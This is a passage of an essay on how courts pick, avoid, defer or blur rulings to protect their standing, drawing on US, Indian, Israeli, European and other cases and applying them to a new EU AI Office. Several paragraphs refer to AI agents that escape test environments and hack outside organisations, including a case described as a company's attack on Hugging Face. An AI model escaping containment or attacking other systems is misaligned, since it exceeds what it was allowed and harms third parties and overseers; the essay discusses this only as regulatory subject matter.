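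Gilbert and Guim argue in *Active Virtues* that if cases that set law against politics weaken a court, then cases where the two agree should strengthen it, and judges should look for them. They call these unity cases. They imagine scoring a decision on two scales, one for how legally correct lawyers think it is and the other for how well it suits the public, interest groups and the government. In the ideal unity case, a unanimous court issues a popular ruling in plain legal terms and publicizes it. Few cases meet this ideal, but a decision only has to score fairly high on both scales to qualify.

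A Mexican case comes close. In 2006 six police officers raided a street market in Querétaro, supposedly to seize pirated goods, destroyed the traders' property and demanded bribes. The traders confronted them and complained to their superiors, who paid for the damage. Five months later the police arrested three indigenous women from the market for kidnapping the six officers. The trial was in Spanish, which the women did not speak, and nobody provided an interpreter. They had to prove their innocence, and they were sentenced to 21 years in prison.

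Amnesty International took up the case, and the authorities released one of the women in 2009. The other two appealed to a circuit court. In March 2010 a Supreme Court judge, Juan Silva Meza, persuaded his colleagues to take the appeal away from that court before it had finished. The Supreme Court judges unanimously acquitted both women and ordered their immediate release. The UN's human rights office and Mexican campaigners praised the decision. It embarrassed the police, but hardly anyone would defend the convictions.

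Gilbert and Guim think judges should balance such cases with divisive ones, much as an investor holds both stocks and bonds. They call this the portfolio theory. Unity cases build up a court's standing and divisive cases use it up, so good judges keep enough of it to decide the divisive cases that the law requires. The theory does not defend judges who seek popularity for its own sake or use it to impose their own policies.

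Their main historical example is a pair of American rulings. In 1966 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's $1.50 tax on voting. Only four states still had such taxes, and Congress had already condemned them. In 1967 the court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, an issue it had avoided in 1955. Gilbert and Guim say that the first ruling made the second possible, but their evidence for this is weak. As they acknowledge, the law obliged the court to hear the tax case, so the justices did not pick it to gain support. Congress had also passed two major civil rights laws since 1964, which probably did more than the tax ruling to prepare the country for the marriage ruling. Gilbert and Guim call their theory tentative, and nobody has shown that a court's standing rises after a unity case and falls after a divisive one in the way the comparison with investing suggests.

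The two scales are still useful for judging the AI Office's likely first cases. A case about agents that escape from tests and hack other organisations would score well with the public, who would readily agree that this is bad, but its legal score is much less certain because of the AI Act's exemption for research. A case against a company that had plainly failed to supply documents the Act requires would be legally strong, but few voters would care about it.

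### Choosing cases without the right to choose

These methods depend on judges being able to choose their cases. The US Supreme Court largely can, and it accepts fewer than a hundred of the thousands of requests it receives each year. Many constitutional courts must in principle decide every proper complaint, though their judges have several ways around this.

Staff can do much of the case selection. Russia's court received about 15,000 petitions between 1994 and 1996. Its secretariat rejected 98% of them for not meeting the legal requirements, which left 300 for the judges, who decided 39. Some of the rejected petitions were surely hopeless, but staff can use their judgment in applying such requirements.

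Judges can also find a technical reason not to answer. The US Supreme Court could not legally refuse the appeal in Naim v. Naim, so the justices sent it back to Virginia, saying the record was inadequate. When Virginia's judges refused to reconsider, the justices let the matter drop. In 1972 they dismissed a same-sex couple's appeal, which they also had to take, in one sentence saying it raised no substantial federal question. Other courts avoid answering by ruling that the person complaining has no personal stake, or that the dispute has come too early or too late. Judges who have already accepted a case can choose to decide only the easy part, as the Russian judges did over Chechnya.

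Scholars disagree about how far this freedom extends. Robert Sharlet argued that the first Russian court should have found a technical ground for refusing the Communist Party case, while Herman Schwartz thought the judges had to hear it because deputies had properly referred it. Epstein and colleagues side with Sharlet and point to how often the second court turned such cases away. Some members of the Russian parliament responded to these refusals by proposing a law that would have made it harder for the judges to refuse certain appeals, but it did not pass.

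Attracting cases takes more ingenuity. In the early nineteenth century, US Supreme Court justices also travelled the country to sit in lower courts, each alongside one local judge. If the two disagreed, the question went to the Supreme Court, so justices sometimes arranged to disagree. Over 200 cases reached the court this way between 1804 and 1864. In 1818 the court had made it harder to punish pirates, in an unpopular ruling whose reasoning John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, privately called "disingenuous, false, and hollow". One of the cases sent up by a divided lower court let the justices retreat from that ruling in 1820.

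India's Supreme Court went further and began to treat letters as lawsuits. In the early 1980s, campaigners told one of its judges, P. N. Bhagwati, that the government was not enforcing a law against bonded labour, in which people work to pay off debts they can never clear. He advised them to write to the court, which turned their letters into a case and helped free many labourers. In about 15 months from January 1987, the court received some 23,000 letters. The judges could choose cases from these letters and learn what large numbers of people were angry about. The AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools could serve the same two purposes.

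Regulators can usually avoid a case by not opening it. If the AI Office decides not to pursue a company, outsiders may never learn that it considered doing so. This is convenient, but it makes it harder to tell whether the office is being prudent or timid. In 1955, by contrast, everyone could see which case the US Supreme Court had refused to decide.

### What people learn from easy cases

An obvious objection to starting with easy cases is that they prove very little. If everybody wanted a ruling, their obedience doesn't show whether a president or a powerful company would obey one they badly wanted to refuse.

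Survey research gives the objection some support. Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson (1992) found no link between Americans' views of particular rulings and their confidence in the Supreme Court as an institution. That confidence depended more on their commitment to democracy. Other political scientists think that people keep a running tally of decisions and that satisfaction slowly turns into loyalty. Dino Christenson and David Glick (2015) found a faster effect after the Supreme Court upheld President Obama's health insurance law, when confidence in the court fell among conservatives and rose among liberals. Gilbert and Guim also think individual rulings matter, arguing that it is implausible that rulings could have no effect no matter how bad they were. Their argument is reasonable, but it gives more reason to think that terrible rulings do harm than that popular ones do lasting good.

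Pakistan offers a harder test, because its judges came to depend on the public support they had gained. Iftikhar Chaudhry, who as a judge had helped to validate General Pervez Musharraf's military takeover, became chief justice in 2005. He set up a unit to collect complaints from letters, emails and news reports, and the court used it to take up hundreds of cases on its own initiative, many of them about police brutality, kidnapping or violence against women. When Musharraf suspended him in 2007, huge crowds protested and the Supreme Court reinstated him. Musharraf removed him again that November under emergency rule, and Chaudhry did not return until 2009, after more protests. The popular cases did not prevent the suspension or the removal, but they probably helped to reverse both. They were not the only cause, since lawyers led the protests and many people were tired of military rule.

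The objection is weaker when the losing side in an easy case cares about losing. Mexico's police lost in public, and so did the officials who had prosecuted the women. People can learn from such a case that judges ruled against an arm of the state and that officials complied. They can't learn that from a ruling nobody minds, such as an order for a company to do what it has already announced it will do. A good early case for an AI regulator might therefore be one where the law is clear, most people agree and the company would still much rather not comply.

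When a leader obeys an unwelcome ruling, people learn only what to expect in disputes with similar stakes. In 1992, the court made Yeltsin undo his merged ministry against his wishes, and one scholar wrote that Russians could see the law was "no longer a toothless tiger". Yeltsin was willing to give up a ministry to avoid a quarrel with the court, but less than two years later, when the presidency was at stake, he suspended the same judges.

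## Asserting a power while the stronger side wins the case

Judges cannot always avoid a case that a powerful government is determined to win. They can still gain from it by letting the government win and writing an opinion that claims a broad power for the court. The government has no order to disobey, and the court can rely on the claim in later cases.

Tommasini calls this an outcome strategy and describes several forms of it. Judges can approve what the government did while declaring that they could have struck it down. They can strike down an earlier government's act that the present one dislikes. Or they can call an act unconstitutional but leave it in force, which Tommasini thinks works less well because it gives the government warning that the government will lose next time.

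### Marbury v. Madison

In the American elections of 1800 the Federalist party lost the presidency and Congress to Thomas Jefferson and his supporters. Before leaving office, the Federalists filled the courts with their own people. President John Adams made his secretary of state, John Marshall, chief justice. Congress created new circuit courts, which freed the Supreme Court's justices from travelling to hear cases, and Adams appointed 42 justices of the peace in the capital. He signed their commissions in his last days in office, but Marshall's department did not deliver all of them in time. Jefferson found the rest on a table and forbade anyone to send them out. In December 1801 William Marbury, whose commission was among those withheld, asked the Supreme Court to order the new secretary of state, James Madison, to deliver it.

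Some historians think the justices' decision to hear Marbury's case prompted Congress to pass the Repeal Act in March 1802, though others think repeal was coming anyway. The Act abolished the new circuit courts and made the justices travel to hear circuit cases again. Congress then cancelled the Supreme Court's sittings until February 1803, because Jefferson feared that the justices would strike down the repeal. His supporters talked of impeaching Federalist judges, and days before the hearing in Marbury's case Jefferson sent Congress evidence against one of those judges. The justices also had a challenge to the Repeal Act, Stuart v. Laird, before them at the time.

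In February 1803, Marshall wrote that Marbury had a right to his commission and to a legal remedy. But Marbury had gone straight to the Supreme Court under section 13 of a 1789 law, and the Constitution lists the few kinds of case that can start there. Marshall held that Congress could not add to the list, so section 13 was void and the Court had to dismiss the case, which it could do without anyone else's cooperation. Jefferson kept the commission, and the only law the Court struck down was one that had expanded its own powers.

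Knight and Epstein's *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* (1996) treats the two cases as a single game between Marshall and Jefferson. Each man cares about whether judges can strike down laws (judicial review), whether the Repeal Act stands, who gets the jobs, and how any impeachment of Marshall turns out. Each result counts as 1, 0 or −1, weighted by importance. For Marshall, judicial review counts triple and the Repeal Act double, while for Jefferson the Repeal Act counts triple and the jobs double. Historians disagree about whether Jefferson wanted judicial review, so Knight and Epstein solve a version of the game for each possibility.

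The method is to work backwards from Jefferson's best reply to each pair of rulings to Marshall's best choice given those replies. The table shows these steps for the version in which Jefferson accepts judicial review and an impeachment would have an 80% chance of success.

| Ruling on Marbury | Ruling on the Repeal Act | Jefferson's best reply | Jefferson's score | Marshall's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
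| No commission, section 13 valid | Upheld | Impeach | 5.6 | −3.6 |
| No commission, section 13 valid | Struck down | Impeach | 3.8 | −4.6 |
| No commission, section 13 void | Upheld | Accept | 6 | 0 |
| No commission, section 13 void | Struck down | Impeach | 3.8 | −4.6 |
| Commission ordered, section 13 void | Upheld | Refuse to deliver | 6 | 0 |
| Commission ordered, section 13 void | Struck down | Impeach | 3 | −4.2 |

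The third row shows Marshall's actual choices. Six days after Marbury lost, the Court upheld the Repeal Act in Stuart v. Laird. Marshall had already rejected the challenge in a lower court. In the model, Jefferson impeaches whenever the justices strike down the repeal, so Knight and Epstein conclude that Stuart v. Laird, not Marbury v. Madison, saved Marshall from impeachment.

The fifth row, in which Jefferson ignores Marshall's order, has the same scores as the third, the ruling Marshall gave, because the model includes no penalty for defiance. (The fifth row is also legally odd, since section 13 was the basis for asking the Court to order delivery.) The advice to choose a ruling that nobody can disobey therefore depends on the tolerance-interval model's assumption that open defiance weakens a court, an assumption that Marbury's case does not test.

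In the other version, where Jefferson opposes judicial review, he would have impeached Marshall whatever the justices did. Since he did not, Knight and Epstein infer that he accepted the power and that Marshall knew it. This is a lot to conclude from one sequence of events, and other assumptions might also explain it. The 80% may also be too high. In 1805 Jefferson's party held 25 of the 34 Senate seats and still could not convict Justice Samuel Chase, though by then the two rulings had given its senators less to be angry about. Marshall took the danger seriously enough to suggest in a letter to Chase that Congress might reverse legal opinions it disliked instead of removing the judges, which would have given up most of the power he had claimed.

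### How new the power was

Historians object that other judges had already claimed most of the power that Marshall asserted. *Original Understanding and the Whether, Why, and How of Judicial Review* (Treanor, 2007) counts 31 cases between the Constitution's ratification and 1803 in which American courts struck down statutes, with little controversy. Federal judges mostly did so to protect courts and juries, or to protect national power against the states. Section 13 concerned the Supreme Court's own jurisdiction, so it was the kind of law that judges were already used to striking down. Some of Jefferson's supporters denied in 1802 that judges had this power, but several of them had wanted judges to use it against Federalist laws a few years earlier.

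Marshall's Court also never struck down a policy of the Jeffersonians, the people its claimed power was supposed to restrain, according to Law & Liberty's *What Did John Marshall Accomplish in Marbury v. Madison?* By the usual count, the justices did not strike down another federal law after *Marbury* until the Dred Scott case of 1857. Douglas (2003), in *The Rhetorical Uses of Marbury v. Madison*, found that the Supreme Court never cited the case for judicial review between 1803 and 1887.

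Whittington and Rinderle (2012), in *Making a Mountain Out of a Molehill?*, also found a few such citations in lower courts. In the Supreme Court, 8% of citations to *Marbury* before 1903 concerned judicial review, compared with 43% after 1958. The change came with *Cooper v. Aaron*, in which the justices quoted Marshall to tell Arkansas officials that the school desegregation rulings bound them. The 1803 ruling is thus good evidence that judges can assert a power without being punished, but weak evidence that asserting the power created it. Knight and Epstein say judicial review took hold because it was politically viable at the time, and reject the idea that a brilliant move by Marshall explains it.

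### The same method in Europe, Israel, India and Colombia

The European Court of Justice came closer to inventing a power. In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer who held shares in one of the companies, refused to pay a bill of under 2,000 lire and argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty that had created the European Economic Community. Italy's constitutional court had just ruled that a later Italian law prevailed over the treaty. In Costa v. ENEL (1964) the European judges ruled that Community law took precedence over national law, although the treaty did not say so. But they gave Costa little help against the nationalisation, which stood.

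Lledó Callejón (2001), in *Strategic elements in judicial interaction with other branches of power*, compares this directly with Marbury and finds the same tactic in a 1970 dispute over a road transport agreement. The European Commission argued that member governments could no longer negotiate such treaties separately. The judges largely accepted its reasoning but let the governments conclude this one. The political scientist Karen Alter explains that governments put up with such rulings because politicians think about the next election, not the next few decades as judges do, and so rarely fight over the reasoning in a case they have won. In the 1978 Simmenthal case, the judges spelled out that Costa required every national court to set aside conflicting national laws at once. The doctrine depended on those courts' help.

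Israel has no single written constitution, but its parliament, the Knesset, has passed a series of Basic Laws. Two from 1992 protect individual rights. In 1993 the Knesset extended debt relief for farming cooperatives, and creditors, including United Mizrahi Bank, complained that this took their property. In the Bank Mizrahi ruling of November 1995, most of the nine judges declared that the two 1992 laws outranked ordinary laws and that courts could strike down laws that violated them. This was a bold reading, because only 32 of the Knesset's 120 members had voted for the more important of the two. But the judges upheld the debt relief as a justified limit on property rights, so the government won the case.

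India's Supreme Court faced a government that wanted to redistribute land. In the Golaknath case (1967), the judges ruled that parliament could not amend the constitution to take away fundamental rights, but they applied this only to future amendments, so the land reforms survived. In 1973 they replaced that rule with one that let parliament amend anything except the constitution's "basic structure", and again let nearly all of the disputed amendments stand. Two years later a lower court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election, and parliament amended the constitution to protect it. The Supreme Court struck down the clause that shut out the courts but upheld her election on other grounds. In 1980 the judges finally struck down the amendment that declared parliament's amending power unlimited.

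Colombia fits this pattern less well, and Tommasini uses it mainly to show the value of waiting. After a dictatorship fell, the interim rulers put constitutional changes to a plebiscite in December 1957. The Supreme Court refused to interfere, but several dissenting judges argued that the power to amend had limits. A majority adopted that idea in 1978 and struck down an amendment.

| Court | Claim made while the stronger side won | First important use | Years between |
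|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 1803 | 1857 | 54 |
| European Court of Justice | 1964 | 1978 | 14 |
| Supreme Court of India | 1967 | 1975 | 8 |
| Supreme Court of Colombia | 1957 (by dissenters) | 1978 | about 20 |
| Supreme Court of Israel | 1995 | 1997 | 2 |

The Israeli judges moved fastest, but they first used the power on a minor rule about licensing investment managers.

### Why such claims last

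A party that has won usually cannot appeal against the reasons for its victory. Politicians could change the law, but they would look petty to voters and colleagues for attacking judges who had just agreed with them. Meanwhile, other people start relying on the claimed power. Marbury's lawyer lost, but any lawyer could use Marshall's argument for the next client. Government lawyers also begin drafting laws to survive review, and in doing so they accept the power as real. When Colombia's leaders planned a new constitution around 1990, they chose their procedure with the Supreme Court's rulings on amendments in mind.

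A claim of power is probably safer when the result of the case depends on it. Marshall had to declare section 13 void to dismiss the case, so nobody could call that ruling unnecessary. His remarks about Marbury's right to the commission were unnecessary, and Jefferson was still complaining about this "gratuitous interference" some twenty years later. Later judges can ignore such remarks more easily. The Israeli judges might have upheld the debt relief without settling whether they could strike down laws, and critics still fault them for settling it.

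### When the claim itself brings retaliation

India is the clearest case of a government that won and retaliated anyway. After Golaknath, parliament amended the constitution in 1971 to say it could change any part of the document. After the 1973 ruling, the government passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and appointed a more sympathetic chief justice. Gandhi retaliated because she planned further amendments and could see that the judges' doctrine would block them, and she had the votes to do it. The advantage Alter describes disappears when politicians look as far ahead as judges do.

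Hungary's government reacted to even less provocation. In December 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down some provisions that parliament had attached to the new constitution and hinted that it might one day review the content of amendments. Within three months parliament, where the governing party had a two-thirds majority, barred the court from reviewing their content. The government had also lost the case, so the hint alone may not explain its response.

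In Israel the reaction took much longer. Judges struck down around twenty laws after 1995, and politicians complained but mostly left the courts' power alone. In January 2023 the justice minister, Yariv Levin, proposed letting a bare majority of the Knesset override such rulings and giving the government control over choosing judges. Supporters of the plan traced the problem to Bank Mizrahi. After huge protests, the Knesset passed only one part of the plan that July, a change to a Basic Law that stopped judges from overturning government decisions as unreasonable.

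The Supreme Court struck down that change in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. It had never annulled part of a Basic Law before, but it had prepared for this step in the same way as in 1995. In 2021 the judges upheld a Basic Law defining Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, while indicating that there were limits to what a Basic Law could do.

The government then turned to the judges. Levin refused to recognise Isaac Amit, who became the court's president in January 2025. In March 2025 the Knesset gave politicians more weight on the committee that selects judges, starting with the next Knesset, which was due to be elected by October 2026. The judges entered 2026 with the powers they had claimed in 1995 and 2021, but faced a fight over who would appoint their successors. Bank Mizrahi was not the only cause of the conflict, since the prime minister was on trial for corruption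 and the governing parties disliked many later rulings. But judges who claim a power quietly may only postpone the argument about whether they should have it.

### The person who loses

This method requires ruling against the weaker side, which sometimes deserves to win. Marshall found that the government had wronged Marbury but dismissed his case. According to FindLaw's *The 200th Anniversary of Marbury v. Madison*, some of the withheld commissions were eventually delivered, but his was not. He lost a minor post with a five-year term, and he could perhaps have tried another court, since the justices ruled in 1838 that a court in the capital could issue the kind of order he sought.

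Fred Korematsu lost much more. During the Second World War he stayed in an area that the army had ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave, and in 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The justices said that laws restricting a single racial group deserved "the most rigid scrutiny", and in 1967 the court quoted those words when it struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. His defeat helped later plaintiffs, but around 120,000 people had been forced from their homes. Epstein and Knight also use the case to show that judges legitimise a government's action when they uphold it, but not when they decline to rule. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the approval "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use.

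The practice seems defensible if honest judges would have ruled against the same person even had the government been weak. The loser then gives up nothing the law provided, and the judges have only chosen how to explain the result. Otherwise they are denying one person what the law provides in order to benefit others, for a reason they can't admit in the opinion. Korematsu's case clearly fails this test, while Marbury's is arguable because many lawyers think Marshall could have read section 13 in a way that left it valid.

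### A regulator's version

A regulator can publish its reading of the law together with a decision not to punish anyone. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this with The DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain software and sold digital tokens. It announced that the tokens were securities, which made such sales subject to its rules, but that it would not bring a case. Other companies' lawyers had to take that reading into account, and in 2020 the SEC won a case against the messaging company Kik on the same theory.

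A regulator's claim to a power is weaker than a court's because judges can reject it and the agency's new leaders can drop it. In 2023 a judge accepted only part of the SEC's argument against the payments company Ripple, and in 2025 the SEC's new leaders dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase.

EU law has a similar weakness. In 1997 the European Commission approved an American company's takeover of Coca-Cola's British bottler but found that the bottler dominated the British cola market. Coca-Cola challenged that finding, and in 2000 the court refused to hear the case because the finding was not binding. The finding stood, but the Commission would have to prove dominance again in any later case.

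The AI Office could use this method to address whether the AI Act covers what developers do in their own test environments. It could investigate a smaller incident, publish its view that the Act applies once an agent can reach outside systems, and find that the developer had managed the risk properly. The developer would have little reason to challenge the decision, and other developers would know what the office expected.

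The Commission could also settle. The Act lets it accept a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. But the company has to agree to a settlement, and a company with good lawyers might accept new safeguards only if the office left out the passage about test environments. The office can issue a finding of no breach without the company's consent.

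Neither would be easy to justify in the case of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Like Marbury, Hugging Face would have a published statement that the law protected it, but the company that broke in would face no penalty.

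## Waiting, avoiding and writing vague rulings

When Marshall let Jefferson win, he still decided the case and said what the law was. Judges can also do less, by turning a case away, announcing a rule that takes effect years later, or issuing an order so vague that nobody can prove a breach. Outsiders often can't tell whether these judges are waiting until they are strong enough to go further or are just afraid.

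### Turning cases away

The US Supreme Court usually avoids an issue by declining the case without giving a reason. Bickel, who named the passive virtues, thought avoidance could keep judges out of trouble and also get legislators to start working out the answer themselves, if judges praised the principle at stake while leaving the question open. Delaney (2016), in *Analyzing Avoidance*, calls this exchange between courts and legislators "dialogue" and describes courts in North America, Europe and South Africa that rely on it.

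The American bans on interracial marriage show how delay can help. The Supreme Court avoided ruling on them in Naim v. Naim in 1955 and struck them down in 1967. In between, legislators repealed many of the bans, leaving only 16 states with one. Public opinion had moved much less, and only 20% of Americans approved of such marriages in a 1968 Gallup poll. The delay probably made the ruling easier to enforce, mainly because fewer states still had a ban to defend, but couples in those states had to wait another twelve years.

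Delaney compares forms of avoidance by when judges use them and how openly they admit it. Judges can refuse to hear a case, hear it but leave the hardest question to the government, or answer every question and leave the remedy to someone else. She suggests that avoidance starts a more useful conversation when it comes late and judges explain it, because politicians then know what the judges think and why they stopped, whereas a refusal without reasons gives them nothing to answer. But if a court says it is stepping back because a subject is too political, people learn that they can make it step back by politicizing a subject.

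The legal scholar Gerald Gunther objected in 1964 that Bickel's approach amounted to "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". Bickel's defenders can reply that a court that politicians have shut down can't insist on any principle. Delaney takes no side on whether avoidance is right, and notes that nobody had yet shown that it protects a court's standing.

### Announcing a rule now and applying it later

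Judges can decide a question but postpone the consequences. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, call this judicial deferral and argue that it has helped courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia. The Indian ruling in Golaknath, for example, applied only to future amendments.

In January 2014 Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country had to elect its president and legislature at the same time. Parties were already campaigning for separate elections that April and July, so the judges let those go ahead and applied the ruling from 2019. The politicians obeyed, and Indonesians voted for both on one day in April 2019. I-CONnect's *The Indonesian General Election and the Weak Constitutional Court* describes the ruling as a sign of weakness, because the judges found a violation of voting rights but did nothing for the person who had complained. In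 March 2014 they also rejected a challenge to the rule that only parties or coalitions with a large share of seats or votes could nominate a presidential candidate. The court rejected around thirty such challenges before striking the rule down in January 2025.

A deadline makes deferral much stronger. In December 2005 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the marriage law unlawfully excluded same-sex couples, but it gave parliament a year to change the law. If parliament did nothing, the judges' wording would automatically become part of the law, so politicians could choose how to make the change but could not defeat the ruling by ignoring it. Parliament's new law took effect on 30 November 2006, one day before the deadline.

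EU legislators built a similar delay into the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose AI models had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission could fine them. The AI Office could delay a fine in a single case by ordering a developer to change its testing by a fixed date and stating what the fine would be if it did not.

### Why an unpopular court writes vaguely

In 1955 the US Supreme Court told southern school boards to end segregation "with all deliberate speed" and set no date. By the 1963–64 school year, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Research has long shown that officials are less likely to carry out vague rulings than clear ones, so it is puzzling that judges write them.

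*The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) explains vague rulings with a formal model of a court and the officials who must carry out its orders. A clear order puts pressure on officials because voters and journalists can see whether they have obeyed it. A vague order removes that pressure but also hides defiance, which spares the court public humiliation. It also leaves room for officials who understand the problem better than the judges do.

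Suppose judges want a ministry to spend 10 on repairing prisons, and the ministry would rather spend nothing. Public anger at openly ignoring the court would hurt the ministry as much as spending 15 if the court is popular, or 4 if it is unpopular. An ignored order lowers the court's standing by 6. If the order asks only for "reasonable improvements", the ministry can spend 2 and say it has obeyed. These numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out much of the model.

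| Court | Order | What the ministry does | Result for the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Precise | Spends 10 | 10 |
| Popular | Vague | Spends 2 | 2 |
| Unpopular | Precise | Openly refuses | −6 |
| Unpopular | Vague | Spends 2 | 2 |

The popular court should write precisely and the unpopular one vaguely. If the ministry wanted good prisons as much as the judges did, even a popular court might write vaguely, because the ministry knows which buildings need work. Under most theories of delegation, legislators should give less discretion to agency officials they disagree with. A weak court that writes vaguely does the opposite, giving the most discretion to the officials who least want to obey.

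This advice helps the court more than the prisoners, who get 2 instead of 10. It also makes evasion look like compliance. Vanberg's other research on Germany suggests that public attention matters too. He found that the constitutional court held back more when voters were unlikely to notice politicians ignoring a ruling.

An AI regulator also has to choose between vague and specific orders. An order to "take appropriate measures" to stop agents from escaping would let a developer write a new policy and change little. An order to cut test systems off from the internet and log every attempt to connect would be easy to check, but it would also be easier to challenge in court, especially if the regulator had misunderstood how the tests work. A new regulator may therefore write vague orders partly because it fears losing in court and partly because it lacks technical knowledge, which hiring more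 technical staff would fix.

### Waiting until retaliation is expensive

Judges who plan to confront a government can choose when to do it. According to Tommasini, attacking a court takes politicians' time from other business, can split their coalition and may lose them votes. They may also regret it if they lose the next election and need independent judges to protect them. These drawbacks tend to be greater when parties compete closely and an election is near, and are smallest just after a clear election victory. The four factors in the tolerance-interval model (salience, clear precedent, public opinion and diffuse support) don't include election timing.

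Colombia fits this account well. In 1955 and 1956 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla controlled the legislature and rewrote the constitution as he liked, and the Supreme Court rejected every challenge to his changes. The judges first struck down an amendment in May 1978, a month before a close presidential election, when President Alfonso López was about to leave office. The amendment would have created an assembly to consider, among other things, a separate constitutional court and a disciplinary system for the judges. López's successor, Julio César Turbay, pushed similar changes through Congress. The judges waited almost two years and struck those down in November 1981, with elections a few months away. When Turbay tried to stop them from reviewing amendments, his coalition split and some of its members defended the court.

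India fits less well. Tommasini says that conditions became favourable after Indira Gandhi lost the 1977 election, but the judges struck down her amendment giving Parliament unlimited power to amend the constitution in 1980, a few months after she had returned to office with a large majority. Judges who cared mainly about timing would have ruled before the election or waited much longer. The Indian judges may have been confident that the public would support them, or they may have decided the case when it was ready.

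Judges may also rule against a failing government because they fear losing their jobs under the next one. Tommasini cites Gretchen Helmke, who studied Argentine Supreme Court decisions from 1976 to 1995 and found that judges ruled against the government more often when it was weak and near its end. She calls this strategic defection. Such judges might look independent when they are shifting their allegiance to the next government.

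Argentina's judges later behaved in much the same way over bank deposits. In January 1990 President Carlos Menem's government converted many bank deposits into long-term bonds. Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine that year, and in December the court approved the conversion. In February 2002, after mass protests had brought down a president and while Congress was moving to impeach the judges, the court struck down a new freeze on deposits. Several judges took part in both rulings. The 2002 ruling did not keep them in office, and by the end of 2005 most of the judges of the Menem period had resigned or lost their seats.

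Regulators can rarely wait for an election to weaken a company, but a company is sometimes more vulnerable than usual, such as after an accident or when it needs government approval for something else. Waiting for such a moment would be risky with AI, because models change so fast that the conduct at issue may be out of date before a case opens.

### How much judges hold back under pressure

The best evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states and relies on them to carry out its judgments. Britain and other long-standing democracies began attacking the court in the mid-2000s, and governments aired their criticisms at reform conferences between 2010 and 2018. In *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, Stiansen and Voeten (2020) coded the positions governments took at these conferences and compared them with the court's rulings up to 2019.

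Stiansen and Voeten used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in rulings against the critics with the change in rulings against similar governments that had not criticised the court. After the criticism, the judges found fewer violations by the established democracies that had complained. Stiansen and Voeten argue that the court appeases these critics because it depends on democracies to be effective.

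Stiansen and Voeten also found that some governments had recently appointed more deferential judges, so part of the fall may come from a successful attack on the court's membership rather than from the judges' strategy. Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, argue that the court also gives way on politically charged issues while remaining strict on others.

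The court has never openly overruled a judgment in a government's favour, so a retreat is hard to see in its official law. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) examined separate opinions by judges on its highest panel, the Grand Chamber, from 1998 to 2018. They found that opinions accusing colleagues of quietly weakening earlier rulings had become much more common in the last decade. These accusations are useful evidence because the judges saw the deliberations. But judges who lose a vote have reason to exaggerate, and other scholars reject the idea that the court has secretly retreated.

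Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is a harder test because it is one of the world's strongest courts. Philipp Schroeder's *Pushing boundaries* covers 417 challenged provisions that the German parliament adopted between 1977 and 2015. The judges struck down 213 of them. Schroeder searched the final parliamentary debates for members who had warned that a provision was unconstitutional. When only the opposition had objected, the judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to strike a provision down than when nobody had. When members of the governing parties had also objected, the judges were about 21 points less likely to strike it down than when only the opposition had.

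This result is surprising, because a warning from a government's own side should be more credible. Schroeder's explanation is that a government that overrides such a warning shows how badly it wants the law, so the judges conclude that it might defy them. Suppose the judges lose 6 points whenever an unconstitutional law stays in force and another 4 if a government openly defies them. If they uphold the law, they are certain to lose 6. If they strike it down, they lose nothing if the government obeys and 10 if it doesn't, so they should strike it down only if the chance of defiance is below 60%. If they lost 14 points from open defiance instead of 4, that threshold would fall to 30%.

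The German evidence is suggestive, but it rests on only 34 provisions that members of the governing coalition had contested. The coalition that had ignored its own members was still in office when the court ruled in only 18 cases, and the threat of defiance should have been weaker in the rest. Some of the objections may also have been wrong. In the early 1990s, more than 100 coalition members called limits on the return of expropriated property in eastern Germany unconstitutional, but the judges later upheld those limits.

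Fear is only one reason courts give way. In *Tactical Balancing*, Kapiszewski (2011) studied 26 major economic cases that Brazil's highest court decided between 1985 and 2004. She argues that judges weigh their own ideology, their institution's interests, public opinion, what elected leaders want, the likely consequences and the law. The dominant consideration can change from case to case, so the court challenged some major policies and endorsed others, a pattern she calls selective assertiveness.

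In those years Brazil's judges avoided a fight with the president over one policy and blocked another. In 1990 the government froze most bank savings for 18 months. The judges refused to suspend the freeze in 1991, and in 1992 they dismissed the challenge because the savers had their money back. Unlike Argentina's judges, they did not approve the freeze. In 1999 they blocked a law that made retired civil servants pay pension contributions, but they allowed the charge in 2004, after the government had written it into the constitution.

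Kapiszewski chose her cases systematically rather than picking only rulings that fit. But an explanation with six considerations can account for almost any ruling after the fact, and she derived the considerations from cases like these. Her work is a good reason not to treat every mild ruling as a clever plan, but it doesn't allow anyone to predict the next ruling.

### What restraint costs

When a court retreats, some people lose its protection. In August 2014 two men, one from Mali and one from Ivory Coast, climbed the fence around the Spanish territory of Melilla, and Spanish police returned them to Morocco without examining their cases. A chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled unanimously in 2017 that Spain had violated their rights. In 2020 the Grand Chamber reversed this, reasoning that the men had chosen not to use legal ways of entering. An analysis published by Columbia University's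 School of International and Public Affairs concludes that the court retreated on the rights of refugees and asylum seekers after the reform conferences.

Vague remedies can do similar harm even when the right person wins. In 2000 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled for Irene Grootboom, who was living in a shack on a sports field, and held that the state had to provide for people in desperate need of housing. The judges set no deadline and did not supervise compliance. Grootboom died in 2008, still living in a shack. *Comparative Avoidance* (Steinman, 2017) points out that a court that announces a right and leaves the remedy to politicians also risks having them openly reject its view.

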